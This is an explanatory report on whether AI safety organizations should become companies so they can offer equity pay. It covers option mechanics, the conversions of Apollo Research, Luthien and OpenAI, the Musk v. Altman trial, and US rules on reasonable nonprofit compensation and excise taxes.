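# Equity Pay as a Reason for AI Safety Organizations to Become Companies

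## The argument that safety organizations need equity to hire

Equity pay consists of shares in the employer, options to buy shares, or promises of future shares. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), pay their researchers largely in equity. Safety organizations, whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks from advanced AI, want to hire many of the same people, but many of these organizations are nonprofits and have no shares to offer. Some people in the field conclude that more safety organizations should be companies.

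The pool of researchers is small. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety worldwide, across 67 active organizations. The largest employer on the list is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, has 31, and Goodfire, a company that builds tools for looking inside models, has 29. University groups add well over a hundred.

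These figures are rough, because McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output and then guessed a number for each organization. The lab figures look low, and one reader put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising on revision, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher. Even if the true count is double, the field is small enough that an organization of fifteen notices when two people leave for a lab. The government institutes have the same trouble as the nonprofits because they have no shares either, and they cannot become companies.

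### Nonprofits, fiscal sponsors and public benefit corporations

Nonprofits may earn profits, and many do, but the law bars them from distributing their net earnings to the people who control them, so the earnings have to go back into the work. In *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation* (1981), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann defined nonprofits by this rule, which he called the nondistribution constraint. The case for equity hiring starts from the fact that a nonprofit cannot issue ownership shares, because they would give their holders part of the earnings and part of the control.

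A US nonprofit that wants its donors to get a tax deduction usually registers as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The IRS's *Exemption requirements section 501(c)(3) organizations* states that the charity must operate exclusively for exempt purposes and that none of its earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. The charity can still pay salaries.

New projects often begin without a legal entity of their own. A fiscal sponsor, an established charity that houses a project and receives donations for it, provides one. *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012), an explainer from the law firm Adler & Colvin, describes two common arrangements. In the "comprehensive" model, the founders become the sponsor's employees or volunteers, and the sponsor has complete authority over the project and its money. In the "re-grant" model, the project stays outside the sponsor, which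 passes donations on as grants while keeping control over the funds. Founders under a comprehensive sponsor own nothing they could divide into shares. They have to leave the sponsor to grant equity, as the frontier model evaluator Apollo Research did when it spun off into a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026).

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public benefit named in its charter. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, notes in its essay *Don't default to nonprofit* that OpenAI and Anthropic both have this form. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not maximize stockholder value, according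 to a summary by the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). Directors therefore have considerable freedom to put the mission first. Outsiders have little power to make them do so, because only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The PBC form matters for hiring because a PBC can grant stock to staff like any other company.

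### How an equity grant works

Startups mostly grant equity as stock options. An option is the right to buy shares at a fixed price, the strike price, within a set period. Suppose a safety company with 10 million shares grants a new engineer options on 50,000 of them, or 0.5% of the company. By comparison, Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* put the median pool for all employees together at 12.1% of the equity at the seed stage, when a startup raises its first substantial money. Carta makes software that startups use to track who owns their shares.

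An independent appraiser values the shares at $1 on the day of the grant. US tax rules push the company to set the strike price, which the engineer pays for each share, no lower than that, so the options offer no profit on the first day. The engineer also can't use them yet, because options vest, meaning they become the employee's own over time. The most common schedule, according to Carta's *How employee stock options work* (2026), is four years with a one-year "cliff". An engineer who quits in month eleven gets nothing. At month twelve, a quarter of the grant (12,500 options) vests, and the rest typically vests month by month. An engineer who leaves after two years can still buy 25,000 shares, but often has only a short time to do so.

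Meanwhile, the company raises money by selling 2.5 million new shares to investors, who then own 20% of it. Walker's *Definitive US Startup Fundraising Benchmarks for 2025* reports that seed rounds usually sell about that much. The engineer still has options on 50,000 shares, but there are now 12.5 million shares in total, so the engineer's stake has fallen from 0.5% to 0.4%. This dilution doesn't necessarily make the engineer poorer, because the company now holds the investors' cash, but every later round reduces the stake further.

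Say that the shares are worth $5 after four years. The engineer can pay $50,000 for stock worth $250,000, a gain before tax of $200,000, or $50,000 per year of work. That gain is only on paper until there is liquidity, a way to turn shares into cash through a stock market listing, a sale of the company, or a share sale run by the company. Before then, the engineer has to spend $50,000, and perhaps pay tax as well, to own something that is very hard to sell. Carta found that in the last quarter of 2024, employees at startups on its platform exercised 32.2% of the grants that were fully vested and would have shown a profit. If the shares never rise above $1, the options are worth nothing.

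### The argument in five steps

The plainest statement of the hiring argument comes from Mawby and Landes, in *AI safety needs startups*. Both have helped run a startup incubator at BlueDot, an AI safety training organization, and Mawby is building a safety company, so they are not neutral. Equity for early employees, they write, is extremely useful for attracting top technical people and is "entirely unavailable to non-profits". That sentence leaves a good deal unspoken. To get from it to the conclusion that a safety organization should become a company, one needs all of the following:

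1. Frontier labs pay their researchers largely in equity.
2. A nonprofit cannot issue equity.
3. Researchers respond to equity when they choose where to work.
4. A safety company's own equity closes enough of the gap to matter.
5. The gain in hiring outweighs the conflicts of interest that equity creates.

Offer letters, compensation surveys and company filings would settle how labs pay, but looser evidence also suggests that they rely on equity. A commenter on Scholl's *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* (2024) said that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs made $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, though this is one person's figure. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, perhaps offers stronger evidence. It reports that when Meta recruited from rival labs in 2025, its offers included compensation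 for the equity that people would forfeit by leaving. Meta would have had little reason to pay for this if unvested shares did not discourage people from leaving.

Nonprofits cannot legally issue equity, and Hansmann's account of the reason is enough to establish this. That restriction does not settle how much cash they can pay.

Whether researchers respond to equity is harder to find out. The best evidence would be their actual choices, such as which offers they turned down, whether they walked away from unvested shares, and whether an organization's applicants changed after it became a company. Surveys about motives are weaker evidence. There is also some reason to expect safety researchers to respond less to equity than employees of an ordinary startup. Hwang and Lund argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that an organization's purpose can align its employees in the way that ownership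 is supposed to. But their aim was to explain the success of businesses without shareholders, from hospitals to the brewer Carlsberg's parent foundation. Hospitals seldom compete for staff with employers that pay several times as much, and the theory doesn't explain how a safety researcher would respond to a lab's offer.

Comparing a small company's equity with a lab's is mostly arithmetic. It requires the size of the grants, the price the shares might reach and the odds of a listing or a sale for each. The engineer in the example made $50,000 a year, on paper, from a company whose shares rose fivefold, and most startups do worse. The right comparison also depends on the person's other offers. For someone choosing between a small company and a university or another nonprofit, the company's options may be the only equity offered.

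Deciding whether the hiring gain outweighs the conflicts of interest requires evidence on how far a financial stake distorts people's judgment, and a view of how much harm that distortion does when the judgment concerns a dangerous model. Other professions are the nearest guide to the first question. People in the field already disagree. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, a post by a career adviser on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns founders that for-profits "massively distort your incentives" and tells them to try a nonprofit first. Mawby and Landes reply that nonprofits have distortions too, such as the need to please grantmakers and to publish at prestigious conferences. They are right, but this does not fully answer the objection, because a grantmaker in this field usually wants the risk to fall, while a customer may want only a report that finds no problems.

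### Shares, investors' cash and freedom from scrutiny

Advocates of the company form tend to group equity with two other advantages. Manifund mentions equity packages and the freedom to pay market rates "without scrutiny" in the same sentence, and Mawby and Landes move from venture capital to pay packages to equity within a few paragraphs. It helps to consider the three separately.

A company can give shares to its staff, and it can also sell shares to investors and spend the proceeds on salaries. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and Hansmann listed its only sources of capital as debt, donations and retained earnings. Mawby and Landes cite an estimate of about $190 billion of venture capital in AI in 2025. They also cite one startup, Flapping Airplanes, that raised $180 million in a single round, which is comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give out in a year. A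 company is also not subject to the rules on nonprofit pay, which allow the IRS to impose a tax when a charity gives an influential insider an excessive benefit.

Only granting shares to staff is about equity as such. A company with rich investors and no option plan could pay very high salaries, free of nonprofit scrutiny, without any employee owning a share. A nonprofit with an enormous donation could match those salaries as far as the pay rules allow. A staff member of the grantmaker Longview made a similar distinction in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Manifund's essay, saying that higher nonprofit salaries are possible, and may be probable if funding becomes abundant, while equity-based pay is "the harder hurdle".

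If researchers stay away because salaries are low, donors can fund higher ones. If boards hold salaries down because they fear the pay rules, a good lawyer may be able to show them how much they can legally pay. A safety organization needs to become a company to hire only if the shares themselves are what attract researchers, or if neither donors nor lawyers can get salaries high enough. The advantages of being a company also have different drawbacks. Escaping the pay rules does not by itself change who has a stake in the organization, but raising money from investors brings in people who may want growth more than safety, and giving staff shares gives each employee a personal interest in what the company is worth.

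### Employer equity and lab equity

In these debates, "equity" can mean either employer equity, which is what staff own in the organization they work for, or lab equity, which is ownership in a frontier lab, whoever holds it. The two bias people's judgment in different directions.

When a safety company charges labs to test their models and gives its evaluators stock options, the options gain value as the company wins contracts. An evaluator whose harsh finding loses a client therefore loses money too, which is a reason to go easy on any lab that pays the company. A researcher who leaves a lab with vested shares and joins a nonprofit or a government institute has a different conflict of interest. The researcher's new salary doesn't depend on any lab, but the shares are a reason to go easy on the former lab, even if it has never paid the new employer.

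Remaining a nonprofit therefore prevents only the conflict that comes from employer equity, because a nonprofit's staff, board and donors can all own lab equity. Becoming a company adds employer equity and does not change any lab equity they hold. For the labs' own safety staff, employer equity and lab equity are the same, because the lab is their employer. Scholl's post is about these staff, who evaluate a lab's risks while holding its shares.

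Corporate law does little to address these conflicts of interest. Under the Delaware Code, owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing profit against the public benefit, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A safety company will probably have to write its own rules if it wants a stricter standard for its directors, or any standard for the lab shares its evaluators hold.

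## What organizations say when they become companies

If equity pay were a main reason for safety organizations to become companies, we would expect those that converted to mention it. Apollo Research and Luthien both announced conversions in early 2026, and neither mentioned it. OpenAI did mention it when it announced its for-profit arm in 2019, and its founders' private emails show how much they had worried about pay before that. Manifund argues most openly that becoming a company helps with hiring, but it is advising other organizations and remains a nonprofit itself.

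### Manifund's advice and the debate about founders

Manifund's essay cites Apollo's conversion, so it dates from after January 2026. Carol, the primary author, and Austin, the second, both of Manifund, list six advantages of for-profits. Companies grow more easily, get quick feedback from paying customers, and don't have to wait for a small circle of trusted grantmakers. They can hire "different and arguably better talent". Their culture favors shipping products, and the money they make can fund the next generation of organizations. The hiring item is two sentences long, and Carol and Austin give no example of a researcher who joined a safety company for its shares.

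Their case rests mostly on growth. A donor who pays 37% income tax can give a charity $100 of earnings but would have only $63 left to give a company, so deductibility makes donations go about 59% further. They consider a hypothetical 10% chance of growing tenfold worth far more. If nothing changes in the other 90% of cases, the expected size is 1.9 times the original, a gain of 90%. That is more than 59%, but by a smaller margin than they suggest, and the 10% is only an illustration. They also make exceptions for groups that publish basic research and for watchdogs of the labs. Many safety organizations do one or the other, and they compete for the same researchers.

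A grantmaker at Longview commented under the essay that it undersold nonprofits at a time when donors may soon have far more to give. Austin's reply was mainly about founders. The founder of a successful company gets rich and can fund other people's projects, Austin argued, while the founder of a charity that spends $100 million a year has to hope that grantmakers agree the work was good. Austin added that equity and salary record who contributed what more clearly than reputation does, and that the prospect of wealth would attract capable founders who aren't fully committed to the cause. Austin concluded that new organizations should be companies by default, and that the big philanthropic funders should pay prizes for good work after the fact.

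The Longview grantmaker agreed that for-profits reward extreme success much better than nonprofits do, and that nonprofit funders should do something about it. But the grantmaker did not accept that a chief executive's fortune shows who deserves the credit, and suspected that senior engineers at many companies contributed more than the chief executive for a tiny fraction of the pay. Nonprofits can also pay their leaders well: the head of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year. The remaining disagreement is whether a nonprofit founder should ever earn more than a low seven-figure sum. In the thread, Carol doubted that richer donors would mean faster grants, and guessed that grantmakers hold back because they fear funding harmful or poor projects, not because they are short of money.

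Austin's argument is reasonable for founders, but it doesn't apply as easily to the engineer with options on 50,000 shares. If the company in that example reached a value of $100 million without further dilution, the engineer's 0.4% would be worth $400,000, less $50,000 to exercise the options. The engineer would welcome that money, but it wouldn't be enough to fund someone else's organization. The size of an option grant is also a poor measure of how much credit someone deserves, because it depends heavily on how early they joined.

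### Apollo Research and Luthien

Apollo Research gave three reasons for becoming a PBC in its announcement of January 20, 2026. Demand for its research and evaluations of frontier models was growing quickly, and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It thought safety research and tooling had fallen so far behind that a much larger effort was needed, and that a PBC could reach that size more easily. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. Apollo did not mention pay, shares for staff or difficulty hiring.

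Most of the details in the announcement are about money and property. Apollo raised a seed round, led by the investor 50Y, to build a separate product team that is starting with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. Investors offered more money than Apollo was raising. Philanthropy still funds part of the governance work and some of the research.

Apollo's new company also had to pay the nonprofit for the intellectual property that Apollo wanted to move, at the value an outside firm assigned to it. If the nonprofit had given the property away, it would have enriched the company's shareholders, which the nondistribution constraint exists to prevent. Staff shares make the price more sensitive, because every employee who owns part of the company gains if the price is too low.

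Apollo's stated reason, "scale," could include hiring, since a bigger Apollo needs more researchers. Apollo didn't explain why a public benefit corporation grows more easily, but investors' money and customers' revenue are enough to explain it, even if staff get no shares. According to Manifund, Elicit, which makes AI research tools and also spun off from a nonprofit, gave scale as its reason too.

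Luthien, a safety organization with two founders, had more immediate reasons. It had joined the January to April 2026 batch of Seldon Lab, an accelerator (a short program that helps startups get going), which requires its participants to be for-profits. That rule alone would have forced the change. Luthien was also still waiting for the IRS to approve its tax-deductible status. Coding agents were spreading fast, and Luthien wanted to ship products as soon as possible, but grant cycles were too slow for that.

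The only shares Luthien discusses are the founders', a class of stock with seven times the usual votes. The founders present this as a way to protect the mission through the early funding rounds. Luthien had no intellectual property to buy back because the founders had assigned theirs directly to the public benefit corporation (PBC).

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI is a frontier lab, not a safety organization in the sense used here, but it began as a nonprofit that had to compete with Google and Facebook for staff. It is also the only case where the founders' private discussions of pay are public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their emails, which were released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against his co-founders and OpenAI's own blog posts.

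Pay was part of the plan from the start. In May 2015 Sam Altman suggested to Musk a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". The nonprofit would have no shares, so Altman proposed paying researchers a competitive salary plus equity in Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran. He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest, because the equity's value would not depend on what the researchers built. Musk disagreed, writing that stock from one organization and a salary from another muddied the incentives. He preferred an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

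The founders went ahead with the nonprofit, and in December 2015 Altman drafted a public statement admitting that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". Three days later he heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to the whole team, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

By February 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was offering new hires a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 yearly bonus, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Brockman discounted the Y Combinator stock by 20% for each of the eight years before holders could sell it, so a $125,000 bonus bought stock that he expected to be worth about $750,000 at the end of that period ($125,000 divided by 0.8 to the eighth power).

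Rivals still paid more. Brockman reported that Facebook was paying one engineer $800,000 a year, much of it in unvested stock, and that Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. The Facebook engineer was close to accepting OpenAI's offer but worried about the pay cut. Goodfellow said money wasn't his main concern, though he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the Bay Area. Musk told Brockman to offer more.

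A nonprofit can therefore give its staff equity of a sort if a wealthy backer has some to spare. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports his testimony that he gave early employees some of his own equity interests, worth a multiple of the $3.75 million he had donated. Few safety nonprofits have a backer like that, and even for OpenAI it wasn't enough. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk: "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." This is the best direct evidence in the emails for the hiring argument, because Brockman was making the offers and writing privately to a donor, although he was also asking Musk to support a major expansion.

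Computing costs seem to have pushed OpenAI toward becoming a company more than pay did. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led much of the research, wrote that OpenAI had to go from 600 GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) to 5,000 as soon as possible, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. Both would take a lot of money. The next day Brockman said that he, Sutskever and Musk all thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure.

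OpenAI (2019) announced the new structure that March. OpenAI LP was a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit, and most of the staff now worked for it. OpenAI said it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people. It said capped returns would let it raise capital and "attract employees with startup-like equity", almost the phrase Altman had used four years earlier.

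Employees, like investors, became limited partners in the company. Each partner negotiated a cap on their return in advance, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. According to a Stanford talk, STVP's *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2024), people who joined earlier had higher caps, much as early employees of an ordinary startup get better terms. All partners signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes, and only members without stakes could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission.

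These rules covered the board, but the staff also had power. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the employees wanted him back, and he returned within days. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, the nonprofit law expert attributes their support to the interest they all had in the for-profit. They may also have liked working for him, but the equity meant to attract staff had given them a financial reason to oppose the board.

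OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it turned the for-profit into a PBC with conventional stock, whose holders all share proportionally in any rise in its value. OpenAI's *Our structure* again lists raising capital and attracting and retaining talent as purposes of the change.

### What the Musk trial showed about pay as a motive

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and OpenAI's side mostly talked about capital. In a filing before the trial, OpenAI (2025) said that it had received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, and that by 2017 it clearly needed more than donations could supply. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money. Coverage of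 the trial also mentioned hiring. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, Ruwitch (2026) wrote that the founders wanted a for-profit both to attract top talent and to raise large sums.

Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyers confronted him with a 2017 journal entry: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reported that in the same notes, Brockman wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics".

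Brockman answered that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also testified that he received his equity in 2018, years before ChatGPT, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would succeed commercially (Daily Tribune, 2026). In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI complained that Musk quoted the journal out of context.

An email that Brockman and Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017 is harder to dismiss. They admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They wrote that they hadn't pushed back on Musk's demand for control because they thought their equity was good enough. They were apologizing to people who had been in the negotiations, years before the lawsuit, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

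Sutskever's career also offers evidence on the other side. He testified that he had turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI at its founding, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026). His OpenAI shares are now worth $7 billion, but OpenAI had no shares to offer when he joined in 2015. Yet two years after turning down that salary to join a nonprofit, he found that the prospect of equity was affecting his judgment.

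On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court therefore never decided what had motivated the founders. Musk's lawyer plans to appeal (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*).

Almost all of this testimony was about founders' wealth rather than hiring. A founder may want a company to get rich without caring much whether the staff get shares. The emails suggest that OpenAI's founders did care, because when Musk proposed terms for a company in 2017, one of Brockman and Sutskever's complaints was that the pool of shares for employees was too small.

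### Why an announcement might leave equity out

Apollo and Luthien may not have mentioned equity pay because it mattered little to them. Or it may have mattered, but the founders of a nonprofit might be uncomfortable telling their donors that they and their staff are about to own shares.

Inferring much from an organization's silence about pay is risky, as OpenAI's example shows. OpenAI's founders discussed pay repeatedly in private, but the 2019 announcement mentioned it only in a few phrases, and in the 2025 court filing OpenAI gave capital as the reason for the for-profit. Someone who read only the filing would not learn that Brockman thought OpenAI was losing staff over pay.

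But OpenAI stated the motive in 2019, so it isn't always too embarrassing to admit. OpenAI and Apollo may have differed because they were writing for different readers. OpenAI ended its announcement by inviting people to apply for jobs, and applicants care about shares. Apollo's announcement invited potential customers to get in touch and explained the change to the foundations that had funded it. Customers and funders don't need to know about option grants, and job candidates can learn about them from an advertisement or an offer letter. Apollo also had more reason to be discreet than OpenAI, because it evaluates frontier labs' models, and shares in Apollo would give its evaluators a stake in keeping the labs as customers.

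Equity pay was more likely a minor motive for Luthien. The accelerator required it to be a company, and its founders, who say publicly that they are tired of waiting for grants and the IRS, would probably have mentioned stock options if those had been a major reason.

Apollo is harder to judge without knowing how many shares it set aside for staff and how many candidates had turned it down over pay before the conversion. The best guess for now is that Apollo, like OpenAI, converted mainly because it needed money to grow, and that being able to grant shares was a useful extra.

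## What a nonprofit may legally pay its researchers

OpenAI's founders offered recruits stock in Y Combinator and SpaceX because OpenAI, as a nonprofit, had none of its own. The law set no fixed limit on the salaries they could offer. A US charity's pay has to be reasonable for the work, but reasonable pay can be very high.

### Why a nonprofit has no shares to give

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), Hansmann gave the reason for the nondistribution constraint, the ban on distributing a nonprofit's earnings to the people who control it. Unlike someone buying a sandwich, a donor who gives $100 to feed people abroad can't easily tell whether the food arrived, or whether the gift paid for any food that the charity wouldn't have bought anyway. If the charity had owners, they could keep part of the money without the donor finding out. Hansmann called this "contract failure", and argued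 that donors prefer nonprofits because the people in charge can't lawfully keep what they save by doing less. Managers can still pay themselves too much, so the ban also needs a rule about pay.

Hwang and Lund think this account is outdated. In a summary of their paper for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025), they point out that students can now learn plenty about universities from rankings, that most dental practices are for-profit even though patients can't judge the work well, and that Patagonia has a nonprofit form although anyone can judge a jacket. These are fair objections to a general theory of nonprofits. But a donor to AI safety is still in much the same position as Hansmann's donor to famine relief. The donor can read the papers a grant paid for, but can't observe how much they reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

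US tax law bans "private inurement", in which a charity's earnings benefit an insider. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains that insiders are people with control or influence over the charity, whatever their job title. The IRS treats any amount of inurement as grounds for revoking a charity's tax exemption, and courts apply the ban to a charity's assets as well as its earnings. A separate ban on private benefit covers benefits to anyone, insider or not, but allows incidental amounts. Overpaying an insider can break both rules, and overpaying a researcher who isn't an insider can still break the ban on private benefit.

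A charity must also dedicate its assets to an exempt purpose if it closes. A share in a charity would therefore pay no dividends while the charity existed and nothing when it dissolved, so an engineer would not give up a lab's stock for one. The Congressional Research Service does mention an exempt organization that had shareholders. It ran a fair, and the IRS let it give the shareholders free passes because the passes helped promote the fair.

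### Reasonable pay

A salary does not count as a distribution of earnings if the work is worth the money. *Easier Compliance Is Goal of New Intermediate Sanction Regulations*, Miller's guide to temporary rules issued in 2001, defines reasonable pay as what similar enterprises would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. Miller ran the IRS's exempt organizations office at the time. The test comes from section 162 of the tax code, which governs the salaries a business may deduct, so in principle it is no stricter for a charity than for a company.

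A board therefore has to find out what others pay. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allows it to look at pay for comparable positions at similarly situated organizations, "both taxable and tax-exempt", so a safety nonprofit isn't limited to other charities. The board may also use independent salary surveys and written offers from similar institutions competing for the same person.

How much a nonprofit may pay depends on what "similarly situated" means. In one of the regulation's examples, a university wants to pay its president $600,000 (the regulation uses units rather than dollars) and relies on a national survey in which presidents earn between $100,000 and $700,000. The survey is inadequate because it doesn't separate large universities from small ones. Once the board has figures showing that comparable universities in the same area pay $200,000 to $300,000, it can defend $275,000.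 In another example, a charitable hospital properly relies on a custom survey of both for-profit and nonprofit hospitals, sorted by size and services.

A nonprofit with 30 staff would have trouble using the pay of OpenAI's chief executive to justify its own director's, because the two jobs differ too much. It could more easily use an AI lab's pay to justify a research engineer's, because someone who builds evaluations of dangerous capabilities may do nearly the same work at either place, and the lab may have made that engineer a written offer. It's unclear under the regulation whether a lab with thousands of employees is a "similar institution", so a careful board would also want figures from smaller AI companies.

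The board must also decide how to count the lab's shares when it compares pay. None of the regulation's examples involves an employer that pays mostly in stock. One commenter, quoted earlier, put pay for mid-level lab engineers at $800,000 to $900,000, about two-thirds of it in equity. Counting only the cash supports a salary of somewhat under $300,000, while counting the equity too supports one above $800,000. The board has a good argument for counting everything, because the rules include noncash pay when testing a charity's own packages. But unvested shares in a private company are hard to value, and a cautious lawyer would discount them.

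The board can get considerable protection by following a procedure, which the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption* describes in three steps:

1. People with no conflict of interest approve the pay in advance.
2. They first obtain and rely on suitable comparisons.
3. They record the basis for the decision at the time.

The IRS then presumes that the pay is reasonable, and can overturn the presumption only with enough evidence against the board's comparisons. A director whose own pay is being set may answer questions but must leave before the debate and the vote. The board may go above the range it found if it writes down why. An organization with annual receipts under $1 million needs figures from only three comparable organizations in similar communities. Under the regulation, a small theater's telephone survey is enough, so a new safety group could collect its figures in an afternoon. A board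 that skips the procedure doesn't break the law, but it would have to defend the salary on all the facts if the IRS asked.

### Penalties for excessive pay

Until 1996 the IRS could do little about an overpaid charity executive except revoke the charity's exemption. Congress then added section 4958, which taxes the person who was overpaid. Suppose a nonprofit pays its executive director $700,000 and the IRS establishes that $500,000 would have been reasonable, an excess of $200,000. At the rates in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*, the director owes a tax of 25% of the excess, or $50,000, and must also return the excess to the charity. A director who doesn't correct the transaction in time owes a further 200%, or $400,000. Board members who knowingly approved the payment jointly owe 10% of the excess, which here is $20,000, the maximum per transaction. They usually owe nothing if they relied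 on a professional's reasoned written opinion or met the three requirements above. The IRS can still revoke the charity's exemption in a serious case.

Section 4958 applies only to people who have had substantial influence over the organization in the previous five years, and to their relatives and the entities they control. Voting board members, chief executives and finance chiefs always count. Miller thought that the "vast majority" of charity employees would fall outside the rules. Staff paid below a certain amount are generally exempt. The threshold was $85,000 in 2001 and has risen since, but a researcher with a competitive offer from a lab will still earn more. The IRS then judges from the facts whether the researcher has substantial influence. Founding the organization, controlling much of its budget or running a substantial part of it suggests influence. Taking no part in management,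 or reporting to someone without substantial influence, suggests a lack of it.

An engineer at a nonprofit with several layers of management is almost certainly outside section 4958. In a group of fifteen, though, the engineer may report directly to the founder, and the head of evaluations may run half the organization. The nonprofit needs to set their pay as carefully as the director's.

Section 4958 does not apply to fixed payments under a first contract with someone who had no influence over the organization before signing it, so even a new director can sometimes be exempt. Miller called this "a very important exception", and it would suit a nonprofit recruiting its research director from a lab. The payment can follow a formula, as long as nobody has discretion over the result. The exception ends if the contract is renewed, if the pay changes significantly, or on the first date the charity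 could end the contract without the employee's consent or a substantial penalty. This last condition makes the exception much less useful for ordinary at-will employment. The bans on inurement and private benefit still apply to payments covered by the exception.

### The tax on pay above $1 million

Even a reasonable salary can cost the nonprofit extra. Since 2018, section 4960 has taxed employers on pay above $1 million a year at the corporate tax rate, currently 21%. For a researcher who earns $1.5 million, the nonprofit owes $105,000 on the $500,000 above the threshold, which brings the cost to $1,605,000 before payroll taxes and benefits. At $3 million, the tax is $420,000. The threshold doesn't rise with inflation, as the Journal of Accountancy notes, so the tax will affect more people over time.

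Until recently the tax mostly affected executives, because it covered only a charity's five highest-paid employees and anyone who had been among the five in an earlier year since 2017. The tax law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, removed that limit. According to the IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026), the tax can cover any employee for tax years that begin after December 31, 2025. In the accompanying announcement (IRS, 2026), the agency's chief executive described a change from a limited group of executives to "potentially any highly compensated employee".

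Suppose a new nonprofit pays ten researchers $1.5 million each and everyone else less. Under the old rule, it would have owed $525,000 in its first year because the tax applied to only five of them. It would now owe $1.05 million because the tax applies to all ten. Licensed doctors and veterinarians are exempt for their medical work, but researchers have no equivalent exemption.

The IRS reads the amended statute as covering fewer former employees than its literal wording, which includes everyone who has worked for the charity since 2017. Under the IRS's reading, people who left before the new rule took effect count only if they were already among the five highest-paid under the old one. Anyone employed from 2026 onward counts permanently, with exceptions for some people who do limited or unpaid work for the charity. Charities may rely on this reading until the IRS proposes formal regulations.

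Congress modeled the tax on a rule that stops public companies from deducting some executive pay above $1 million. Wilson (2025) argues in *The Fallacies Behind the Excise Tax on Excessive Charity Compensation* that the two rules are not mechanically equivalent. A young safety company isn't publicly traded, so the deduction limit doesn't apply to it, and it would owe no excise tax on the same $1.5 million salary. The advantage of being a company is therefore 7% of that salary, and nothing on salaries below $1 million.

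### Lawful substitutes for equity

A charity can pay bonuses, which count toward total pay. A board usually can't show that a bonus is reasonable before it knows the amount, but the regulation makes an exception for capped bonuses. If the evidence supports total pay of $700,000, the board can approve a salary of $500,000 and a discretionary bonus of up to $200,000, and the presumption applies from the day it signs the contract. A bonus can reward good research, but it can't give the researcher a share of the organization's future value.

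A nonprofit can imitate equity vesting with retention awards or deferred pay. It might promise a researcher on a salary of $700,000 another $1.2 million for staying four years. Under Section 4960, pay counts as paid once the employee no longer risks losing it. If the whole award vests at the end of year four, the researcher's pay for that year is $1.9 million and the nonprofit owes $189,000 in excise tax. If $300,000 vests each year, the researcher never earns more than $1 million in a year and the nonprofit owes no excise tax, but the researcher has less reason to stay all four years.

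The employee also generally owes income tax on deferred pay when it vests, even if the cash comes later. The charity can let the deferred sum grow with outside investments, but it can't tie the growth to a share price of its own. The researcher therefore waits as they would with startup options, but without the chance of a fivefold gain. Large severance payments are a worse choice, because section 4960 can tax most of the payment if it reaches three times the employee's usual annual pay, even when the total is below $1 million.

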